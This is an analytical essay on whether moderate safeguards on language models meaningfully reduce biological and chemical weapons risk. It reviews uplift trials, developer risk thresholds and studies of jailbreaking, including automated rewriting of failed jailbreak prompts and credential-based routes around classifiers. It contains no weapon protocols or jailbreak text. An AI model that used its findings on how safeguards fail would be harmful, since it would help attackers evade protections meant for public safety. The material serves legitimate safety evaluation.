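# Attacker expertise, jailbreaking skill and the help a bypassed language model gives to weapons work

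## The two skills an attacker needs and the argument built on them

A large language model is an AI system, trained on an enormous body of text, that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. Because the text includes scientific papers and textbooks, a capable model can explain a good deal of virology and chemistry, some of which would help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the leading models, try to stop their models from giving that help, and the measures they use are called safeguards.

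Developers use several safeguards. They train a model to refuse harmful requests. They run classifiers, which are separate programs that read the user's messages and the model's answers and block the exchange if it strays into weapons work. They look for misuse and close the accounts behind it. They also check who a customer is before providing a version that refuses less, as OpenAI did on 30 October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology research model that runs on the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions in a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and only organisations that OpenAI has approved may use Rosalind.

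A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Some jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful questions in a domain, so its user needs no new skill for each question. Anthropic designed its stronger safeguards mainly against universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes weeks or months, and the company expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers in that time (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). If so, a jailbreak that yields one good answer is of little use. Anthropic admitted that it could be wrong, since a person might draw up a whole plan in one session and carry it out without further help. A shared jailbreak is one that its finder has published, sold or passed on.

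Uplift is the gain in a person's performance, or in their chance of success, over what they could do without the model. Researchers measure it with an unrestricted model, a version that answers every request, as if the safeguards had failed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the usual design. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The result is closer to an upper limit than to what a real attacker would get, because many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. When Anthropic compared jailbroken answers with unrestricted ones on eight test questions, the unrestricted ones scored higher on seven.

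### Two skills and four kinds of attacker

A person draws on two separate abilities to get weapons help from a safeguarded model and then use it. Domain expertise is knowledge and practical skill in the relevant science, such as knowing how to grow cells and how to tell that a procedure has gone wrong. Jailbreaking skill is the ability to find or adapt jailbreaks, which comes from long experience with how models fail. A person can have either ability without the other, so a "novice", meaning someone with little or no domain expertise, may still be skilled at jailbreaking.

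An attacker may have weapons expertise, jailbreaking skill, both or neither. The table shows the gains that people commonly assume for these four kinds of attacker when they argue for safeguards.

| | Little jailbreaking skill | Jailbreaking skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Little domain expertise** | Ordinary novice: much to gain, stopped | Novice who can jailbreak: much to gain, gets through |
| **Domain expertise** | Ordinary specialist: little to gain, stopped | Specialist who can jailbreak: little to gain, gets through |

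The argument depends almost entirely on the top right-hand cell. If novices who can jailbreak are rare, and specialists have little to gain from a bypassed model, safeguards can be effective even if some people get past them.

Real attackers fit the table less neatly than this. A group has the combined skills of its members, so a novice whose friend has the skill he lacks belongs on the right-hand side. Some specialists also need no jailbreak, because their expertise, or a job that goes with it, can give them access to a model with fewer safeguards. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed the customers it exempts from its classifiers after vetting them, including a large life sciences company with room for up to 10,000 exemptions. An attacker who worked at such an organisation, or who stole its credentials, would face fewer safeguards than the public does. Anthropic called this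 route unlikely, "though not implausible".

### The argument

The defence runs as follows.

1. Uplift is largest for novices.
2. Novices cannot jailbreak.
3. People who can jailbreak do not need the help.

Therefore safeguards of moderate strength, strong enough to stop novices, remove most of the risk.

The conclusion matters because nobody knows how to build safeguards that stop everyone, and developers do not promise to. Anthropic interpreted its own standard as requiring "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm, and rejected the interpretation that safeguards must be 100% effective. The three premises explain why that could be good enough, since any help that got past the safeguards would go to people who could have managed without it.

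Each premise is open to question, and the first depends on how uplift is measured. In an invented example, the model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 1% and a specialist's from 10% to 12%. The novice's uplift is larger as a ratio, at 100 times against 1.2, but the specialist's is larger as a difference, at 2 percentage points against 0.99. The difference determines how many more attacks succeed. Anthropic reports its own trials mainly as ratios. For Claude Opus 4, it reported an uplift of 2.53 times, from a score of 25% with the internet alone to 63% with the model.

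The second premise depends on safeguards at least as much as on novices. Anthropic says that when it first committed itself to stronger protection, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use", so a novice could find one with a search engine. The classifiers changed that, at least in testing. In a public challenge on an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on a first question about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight questions, and each of the four spent an estimated 33 hours or more. Those figures are for people who tried to find a jailbreak themselves, but the premise as worded also covers novices who receive one from somebody else, and their position is different.

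The third premise, that skilled attackers "do not need the help", could mean that they would succeed without the model, or merely that the model adds little. A competent microbiologist who lacks one speciality or is short of time fits neither description well. When Anthropic considered attackers who find a universal jailbreak unaided, it judged them unlikely to succeed in 2025 because a lone attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before the many paid and amateur testers looking for the same thing. That reasoning does not rely on the third premise, and it holds or fails regardless of how much biology the attacker knows.

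### How developers describe the attacker

The premises also underlie the frameworks developers use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, developers define that threshold by describing the person the model would help.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two such thresholds. A model reaches the first when it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 uses that wording and gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concerns the same kind of person. The first threshold already applies to current models, and Anthropic released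 Claude Sonnet 5.5 treating it as having these capabilities.

The second threshold concerns novel weapons. In February 2026, a model reached it if it could significantly help an actor, typically a moderately resourced team backed by experts. Anthropic's list of versions shows a revision on 26 May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do, from design to deployment, what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A later version, in force since 8 July 2026, changed other parts of the policy.

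Anthropic calls the May revision a clarification and says its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold still apply. But on a plain reading, the threshold has moved. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing anyone on it would seem to meet the old wording but not the new. The new wording also describes a different actor, a team that has money and staff but lacks one person with rare expertise. Anthropic judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not fill that gap. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines that conclusion from outside the company.

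OpenAI's equivalent is the High level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition, which covers a model that gives meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is a good deal more than a random member of the public has. It also measures the help against the tools available in 2021, so the uplift includes everything newer tools have added. The level above, Critical, is for models that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but at the end of October it still placed GPT-Rosalind-6 at High for biology and chemistry.

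None of these descriptions specifies how good the attacker is at jailbreaking. Jailbreaking comes up only in the safeguards that each threshold calls for. For the first threshold, Anthropic recommends measures that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For the second, it recommends stronger measures, so that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. The required resistance to jailbreaks therefore rises with the attacker's domain expertise and budget, which makes sense if jailbreaking skill rises with them. Money can presumably buy that skill, but it is less clear whether a biology degree brings any, and the arrangement is an awkward fit for someone with a basic degree who is very good at jailbreaking. Anthropic says it is unsure about attackers' characteristics and skill levels, among other things.

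### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, 900 of them novices and 100 with training in the field. An unrestricted model would raise each novice's chance of success by 1 percentage point and each trained attacker's by 0.1 point. The expected number of extra successes in each group is the number of people times the share who get access to the model's full help times the gain per person. With no safeguards everyone has access, and the model causes 9.1 extra successes on average across the two groups.

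Suppose that, with moderate safeguards added, 2% of the novices (18 people) and 20% of the trained people (20 people) can jailbreak the model. The table gives the expected number of extra successes in this case and in two variations.

| Case | From novices | From the trained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 9.00 | 0.10 | 9.10 |
| Safeguards: 2% of novices and 20% of the trained get through | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
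| A shared jailbreak reaches half of everyone | 4.50 | 0.05 | 4.55 |
| Safeguards as in the second row, but the trained gain 2 points | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The second row shows the case the argument's defenders have in mind. The safeguards let 38 people through but remove about 98% of the risk. The remaining risk comes almost entirely from the 18 novices who can jailbreak, so the second premise has to be a claim about the rate of jailbreaking skill among novices, and the remaining risk is nearly proportional to that rate. If 4% of novices could jailbreak instead of 2%, the total would nearly double, to 0.38.

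The shared jailbreak tests the same premise in another way. In the third row, novices who have learned nothing about jailbreaking receive a jailbreak, and half of the original risk returns.

Raising the trained attackers' gain to 2 points tests the third premise. It also tests the first, since a trained person now gains more from the model than a novice does. The total nearly triples, and trained attackers account for more than two-thirds of it. The safeguards still remove about 95% of the risk, because the total without them would now be 11. With these numbers, an error in the third premise raises the risk far less than a jailbreak that spreads. But this comparison treats all successes as equal, and a trained attacker's success might well be worse than a novice's.

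The example also separates two claims that the argument combines, that few people get through and that those who do gain little. If the 38 people who get through in the second row were a random draw from the 1,000, their average gain would be 0.91 points and the expected total would be 0.35. The actual total is 0.20, because the people who get through are disproportionately trained and the trained gain little. Most of the protection, the fall from 9.1 to 0.35, therefore comes from access being rare. Who can jailbreak accounts only for the further fall to 0.20. In the fourth row, a random draw would give 0.42, but the actual total is 0.58. Trained attackers' greater skill at jailbreaking adds to the risk there because they have the most to gain.

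## Who gains most from an unrestricted model

The gains per person in the example above were made up. Researchers have tried to measure real ones, mostly in small trials, and whether the results support the first premise depends on how gain is defined. One measure is the relative gain, which is a person's result with the model divided by their result without it. Another is the level reached, which is how good the result with the model is. The main worry is the chance of a working weapon, which no trial measures directly.

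The three differ widely when a task has many steps that must all succeed. In one of its trials, Anthropic had graders check written laboratory protocols for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person avoids each mistake independently with the same probability, p. The chance of avoiding all 18 is p to the power of 18. The table gives this chance for an imaginary novice and an imaginary specialist.

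| | p without the model | p with the model | Chance of no mistakes, without | Chance of no mistakes, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 0.40 | 0.70 | about 1 in 15 million | 0.16% |
| **Specialist** | 0.90 | 0.95 | 15% | 40% |

The specialist's chance of a flawless protocol rises by 25 percentage points and the novice's by 0.16. The novice's chance is still tiny, even though it has grown about 24,000-fold. A trial that scored protocols by the share of mistakes avoided would instead show a gain of 75% for the novice and about 6% for the specialist, and most readers would wrongly conclude that the model mainly helps novices. Real mistakes are not independent, and a flawless protocol is not a weapon, but the pattern does not depend much on the exact numbers. When one mistake ruins the protocol, help is worth most to people who were already making few mistakes, though not to people who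 were making none.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is designed like a medical trial. Researchers recruit people with a chosen level of training and randomly assign them to two groups, called arms. The control arm has only the internet, and the other arm also has a model. Both arms get the same task and the same amount of time, and ideally the graders do not know which arm a result came from. If the arms are large enough, random assignment spreads talent evenly between them, and the remaining difference in results is the uplift.

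If participants use the public version of a model and gain nothing, nobody can tell from the result whether the model was useless or refused to help. Testing an unrestricted model avoids this problem because it doesn't refuse.

The measured benefit also depends on the choice of outcome. Exam questions are easy to mark and show the largest gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Written plans are closer to what an attacker would have to produce, and laboratory work is closer still. But laboratory work is slow and expensive, and so few novices succeed at it that there are few successes to compare.

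Trials of any kind are scarce. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven leading developers had such a trial to show in July 2025. This was Anthropic's trial of weapons-acquisition plans, described earlier, with groups of 8 to 10 people recruited through two contracting firms. Trials with groups that small can detect a large effect but will usually miss a modest one.

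### The laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest trial so far of whether models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet alone, with AI tools blocked on the devices and the network.

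Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no teacher or protocols. They were told only what they had to achieve, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

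Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance.

With only nine successes in total, however, the trial was unlikely to detect a modest effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The specialists and practised forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore much stronger evidence against the large effect they had planned for than against a modest one.

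The rest of the data lean towards a modest effect. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a model's help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and even some harm, but it makes a large effect on the average task unlikely. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, so models helped novices get further without noticeably increasing the number who finished.

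It is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the help an attacker would get. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, both of which the trial supplied, and join the tasks into one project. But an attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, and would have newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an estimate of the worst case, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026.

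### Trials with trained people

Few trials have compared two levels of training directly. OpenAI reported one in January 2024, in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is long out of date, so the trial is not evidence about current risk. Still, the experts gained more than the students on both measures, which is the opposite of what the first premise implies.

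Anthropic has published a longer series of tests in which participants with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders scored it. The table gives the results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's tests. The control scores and the gains in points are calculated from the ratios.

| Model | Score with the model | Score with the internet alone | Ratio | Gain in points | Critical failures (of 18) |
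|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | 40% | 31% | 1.32 | 10 | 9.6 |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 50% | 27% | 1.82 | 22 | 8.4 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 67% | 34% | 1.97 | 33 | 5.8 |

Better models gave trained people more help, at least over this period, and the ratio understates the increase. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the gain in points grew by half, but the ratio barely changed, partly because the control group in the later trial had four days instead of two and did better.

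Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4 in the acquisition trial, which allows a rough comparison with less trained people. The ratio there was 2.53 and the gain was 38 points, against 1.82 and 22 points for the PhD-level participants. This is about the best direct support for the first premise, but it is not very strong, because the tasks and marking schemes were different and a 38-point gain on one scheme may not be worth more than a 22-point gain on another.

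None of these participants produced a protocol that would have worked. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had decided that either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would count as an important signal. Opus 4.5 met neither criterion, though it narrowly missed the first. In the next round, 12 biologists with an unrestricted Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet wrote significantly worse protocols than the Mythos Preview group. In five other runs, the model worked by itself and did about as well as the people it had helped.

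An average of 4.3 failures would have met the earlier mark, but by then Anthropic was using a stricter one, fewer than 1.8, which it justified by saying that the protocol was already known and published. There is a case for this, since the stricter mark is closer to where the danger starts. If the failures were independent, as in the calculation above, an average of 4.3 would mean a 0.7% chance of a protocol without any, and an average of 1.8 would mean a 15% chance. But a mark gives little warning if it is moved just as a model reaches it, and the trained participants' results had improved a great deal in the meantime.

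The trials above mostly measure relative gain. Other exercises give a better measure of the level participants reached, and in those expertise clearly matters. Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists with no weapons background up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and expert graders found that none of the plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Specialists in virology and weapons defence who worked with the same model consistently produced plans that they judged largely feasible. Some of this is surely due to the specialists' own expertise, since they could produce credible plans without the model. The median specialist rated the model 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time.

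Anthropic's judgement shifted with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, when it concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also found that users with more scientific expertise got more out of the model. In chemistry, experts rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, while ratings of its help to PhD chemists outside the field clustered at moderate. Yet the third premise holds that experts do not need the help. Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace a world-leading specialist, but that judgement does not cover how much the model helps teams that already have one.

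One result from the same round points the other way. Anthropic ran an exercise on defending rice against an engineered plant disease, in which three plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists each worked with a person skilled at using language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic suggested that access to the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". Independent graders estimated that the work, done in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

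That is impressive, but only six teams took part. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. Every team also used the model, so the exercise measured the level each team reached but could not show who had gained more. In a repeat with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did marginally better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart (Anthropic reads this as generalists largely overcoming the gap). The most natural reading of both exercises is that a model narrows the gap between a biologist in the right speciality and one in a neighbouring speciality. A general microbiologist with a PhD and an expert assistant is very different from the novice in the first premise.

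The evidence on trained people covers only planning on paper, because no published trial seems to have compared trained biologists' laboratory work with and without a model. The laboratory evidence therefore covers only novices.

### What holds novices back

The usual explanation for the gap between good answers and poor laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that is hard to put into words and mostly learned by doing. A written protocol does not give its reader a steady hand or the ability to notice when a cell culture looks unhealthy, and a text-based model can pass on only some of this. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text has to describe.

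But the same trial suggests that manual skill is only part of the problem. Cell culture is reputed to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the participants without models managed it. An earlier pilot by Anthropic, with only eight people and fairly basic tasks, showed no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without the model. Novices in the 2025 trial struggled with assembling DNA, where much of the work is choosing the right sequences and reagents. The models often gave wrong answers on this task. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they did not request the correct materials more often.

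Novices are also limited by being unable to recognise a bad answer, so they carry on with it. A trained person would notice the mistake, or at least become suspicious, and ask again. Anthropic observed, in feedback it compiled on Mythos 5.1, that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who did not carried the errors forward. Staff fellows with science backgrounds, working from instructions similar to the experts', produced plans that were only marginally feasible.

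This also makes people's impressions of uplift unreliable. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview told Anthropic, independently of one another, that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this may seem so because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used the models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

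Skill at using models may also limit the benefit. Participants varied enormously in how much they used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. However, heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience of biology changed the benefit, but nearly everyone in the trial had so little experience that this result is almost no evidence about the difference between a novice and a specialist.

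### Novices first, or trained people first

Anthropic said in 2025 that its evaluations focused on non-experts, a choice informed by talks with biodefence specialists. One argument for this focus is that novices vastly outnumber virologists, so if a model removes the need for training, far more people could attempt an attack. On this view, even a small gain per novice matters because so many people might have it.

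The opposing argument is that the people already closest to building a working weapon will be the first to succeed. A trained person knows how to run a laboratory and spot a failed step, and may lack only one speciality, which is the kind of gap a model is good at filling. A novice lacks nearly everything, so help with one part is not enough. If this is right, trials with novices will give a late warning, because they could keep showing little effect while models were already helping trained people.

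Which group matters more depends on how many novices there are for each specialist among would-be attackers. In the example with 18 mistakes, the model adds about 150 times as many successes per specialist as per novice, so novices would matter more only if they outnumbered specialists by more than 150 to 1. They certainly do in the general population, but nobody knows the ratio among would-be attackers, and it could be much lower because some people get training in order to use it in an attack.

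Refusals and classifiers don't usually depend on how much biology the user knows, so the same safeguards protect against both groups. But if trained people gain a lot, the few who get past them can account for most of the remaining risk, as in the last row of the earlier invented example.

### When models pass expert level

The premise that novices gain more than experts was easiest to believe when models were worse than experts. A virologist gains little from answers worse than her own, while a novice gains something from almost any sensible answer. Models have since overtaken experts on most tests of knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes most public multiple-choice tests in biology as nearly exhausted, with models well above the human baselines. On a harder test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22.1% on questions in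 their own specialities, and Anthropic reported 57.4% for Mythos Preview.

Models are also reaching expert level on some narrower research tasks. For years, one company has given human candidates a problem that involves predicting and designing RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 beat the 90th percentile of those candidates at prediction, and that its best attempt at design beat the best candidate. The comparison may favor the humans, since MCNAIR, reviewing the tests of Mythos 5.1, estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model.

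Once a model's answers are better than a specialist's own, expertise matters less as a source of facts but still helps people check the answers and carry them out. The people who gain most are then those who can do both, so the premise that uplift falls with expertise no longer holds, at least when uplift means additional successes. It stops holding first for people trained in a neighbouring field, who have the laboratory skills and can now get the missing specialist knowledge from the model.

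Novices would catch up if models no longer needed anyone to check them, or if machines took over the hands-on work. Some of this looks likely. Anthropic expects that better software around the model can reduce invented citations and lost requirements in long sessions. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality and tools that automate laboratory work. These changes would in a sense restore the first premise, since novices would have the most ground to make up, but not the third, because trained people would have the same tools and fewer remaining obstacles.

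For now, the weaknesses that keep the best models below the developers' highest thresholds protect mainly against novices. Anthropic said it placed Mythos 5.1 below its second threshold partly because of "a tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch", but a team with that expertise can catch them.

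## Whether novices can get past safeguards on their own

The second premise, that novices cannot jailbreak, is harder to test than the first. Most uplift trials, including Anthropic's and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, removed safeguards, so they don't show whether a novice would get past them.

The premise is about how many novices can jailbreak a model, so it also assumes that the rest can't learn to do it fast enough to matter.

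### A study that left the safeguards on

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices ordinary models with safeguards in place. They recruited 57 people and classed them as biology novices based on the participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. The screening was loose, since one participant's notes mention past laboratory work.

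Ten of the 57 participants came from outside science, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and sociology. Over two months they worked through written and multiple-choice questions, using models on one task and only the internet on the next. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in ability largely cancel out. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. Each usually did one long coding task, either with models or without.

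Participants with access to models could use several at once, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest virology task.

Novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, so they still got more than four in five questions wrong. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is the odds of a correct answer with models divided by the odds without them, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

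| Task | Time limit | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 1.5 hours | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 5 hours | 17% | 78% | no comparison |
| Long virology design task | 13 hours | 58% | 53% | no comparison |

Novices using language models beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so extra time may explain some of that lead. The exam-style results also come from only ten people.

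Models helped on all eight task sets except the long virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so the internet-only group already had much of what a model would have found for them.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. Many novices therefore failed to get help that the models could have given, even apart from any safeguards.

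### What the safeguard figure counts

Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. If that were right, the second premise would be false for ordinary people, and the argument built on it would fail.

The 89.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, mainly because nobody asked the participants about safeguards. After each task, they wrote at least a paragraph of reflections, with prompts about where they had felt stuck, what they had used the models for and when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating. A language model then labelled these reflections using a list of codes, including "jailbreak difficulty" for people who reported struggling with refusals or safety filters. It applied that code to 10.4% of the participants who had models,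 and the 89.6% is the rest of that group.

It therefore includes people who got past a refusal easily, people who never met one and people who met one but did not write about it. The finding is worded more strongly in the abstract and in Scale AI's summary than in the results section. According to the results section, these participants gave "no indication of difficulty". According to the abstract, they "reported little difficulty", which implies that they commented on it. Scale AI's summary describes nearly 90% of participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers".

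The labelling also looks unreliable. A separate code for model refusals appears for 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without. People without a model cannot have met a refusal, so either the code picks up something else or the labels are often wrong. It is also unclear how many people the percentages cover. 57 people took part, but the published shares for participants with models all fit whole numbers out of 77, and 10.4% is 8 out of 77. The unit is probably something like one person's work on one set of questions.

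Some participants were not novices at jailbreaking. Zhang and colleagues say that their sample ranged from science students to "expert red teamers", people experienced in attacking models to find weaknesses, and that some participants in both groups had evaluated models or practised writing prompts. These people belong in the top right-hand cell of the table of four attackers in the first section, which covers novices who can jailbreak. The published figure does not separate them from the rest, so it can't show how the ordinary novice in the top left-hand cell would do.

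The models also had weaker safeguards than today's. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. It was the only Claude model available to them that Anthropic had released under its stricter standard, with classifiers meant to block help with weapons. Participants used a tool supplied by the research team, so they did not risk having their own accounts banned. The study therefore provides very little evidence about classifiers and none about bans.

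On the other hand, an attacker would try harder than the people who did the written tasks. Most of them were staff on hourly pay, with no bonus for good results and presumably little reason to argue with a model that refused.

### Help that needs no jailbreak

The tasks are probably the main reason so few people mentioned safeguards. Participants answered test questions about laboratory troubleshooting, cloning and pathogens, and nobody asked a model to help make a weapon. Most such test questions come up in ordinary research and medicine, so developers let their models answer many of them.

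The long virology task is the exception, and refusals were common there. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on it without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. This was also the task on which novices with models did no better than novices without them. Refusals may work when a task is sensitive enough to trigger them, but the paper that every participant received explains the result at least as well. Zhang and colleagues also left a required section out of the participants' instructions, which makes the scores on this task harder to interpret.

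The study gives more evidence about how much help is available outside the safeguards than about whether novices can defeat them. Novices got much better at virology troubleshooting with public models, and most of them apparently did so without jailbreaking anything. The second premise doesn't matter for that part of the uplift, because novices don't need to bypass safeguards that aren't triggered.

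This changes the invented example in the first section, which assumed that novices stopped by the safeguards gain nothing. Suppose instead that permitted answers give them a tenth of the gain they would get from a jailbroken model, or 0.1 percentage points. The 882 stopped novices would then add about 0.88 expected successes and the 18 who get through would add 0.18, so most of the remaining risk would come from novices who never jailbroke the model.

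The figure of a tenth is made up and could easily be too high. The permitted help may be worth little without the specific answers that safeguards withhold. If every step of making a weapon has to succeed and models refuse to help with one of them, help with the others may add almost nothing. No published trial seems to have measured how much novices gain from a model with its safeguards intact. Such a trial would better indicate the risk from a released model than a trial of an unrestricted version.

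### Untrained people who try to jailbreak

Few researchers have asked untrained people to get past a model's safeguards. The closest thing to a controlled comparison, now dated, is *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 92 people tried to get a believable fake news story out of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that normally refused that request. All of them had used ChatGPT before. They rated their own expertise with language models from 1 to 10, and Yu and colleagues called the lower-scoring half novices and the other half experts, regardless of their scientific knowledge. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop when they wanted.

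Experts got detailed answers more often than novices and more often succeeded several times in different ways, while some novices failed on every attempt. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and all of those plain requests failed. Many novices still succeeded eventually, and Yu and colleagues wrote in their abstract that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise".

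Yu and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 766 failed attempts from the study, testing each new version on GPT-3.5 for up to 100 rounds. It turned 729 of them into successes. For anyone who relies on the second premise, this should be more worrying than the human results, because a novice needs neither skill nor patience to run such a program.

These findings are hard to apply to weapons questions in 2026. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and safeguards against writing fake news are much weaker than those against giving out pathogen protocols. Participants also needed only one success, while a person building a weapon would need many answers. The experts in the study were fairly ordinary users, since few participants rated themselves 8 or above.

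Surveys can at least measure how many people try to get past safeguards. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About 42% of those who answered had had a request refused, and about 28%, or roughly two-thirds of those refused, had tried to get the chatbot to comply anyway. The respondents were drawn from a representative sample in which 36% were weekly users, so about one British adult in ten would have tried.

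Grosse and Ebert asked users whether they had ever tried to jailbreak a chatbot, not whether they had succeeded, although they write that those who had tried "jailbroke" their chatbots. The motives were mostly harmless, split about evenly between entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting a particular piece of information. Users who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots tried more often, but knowledge did not predict trying once the researchers accounted for other factors.

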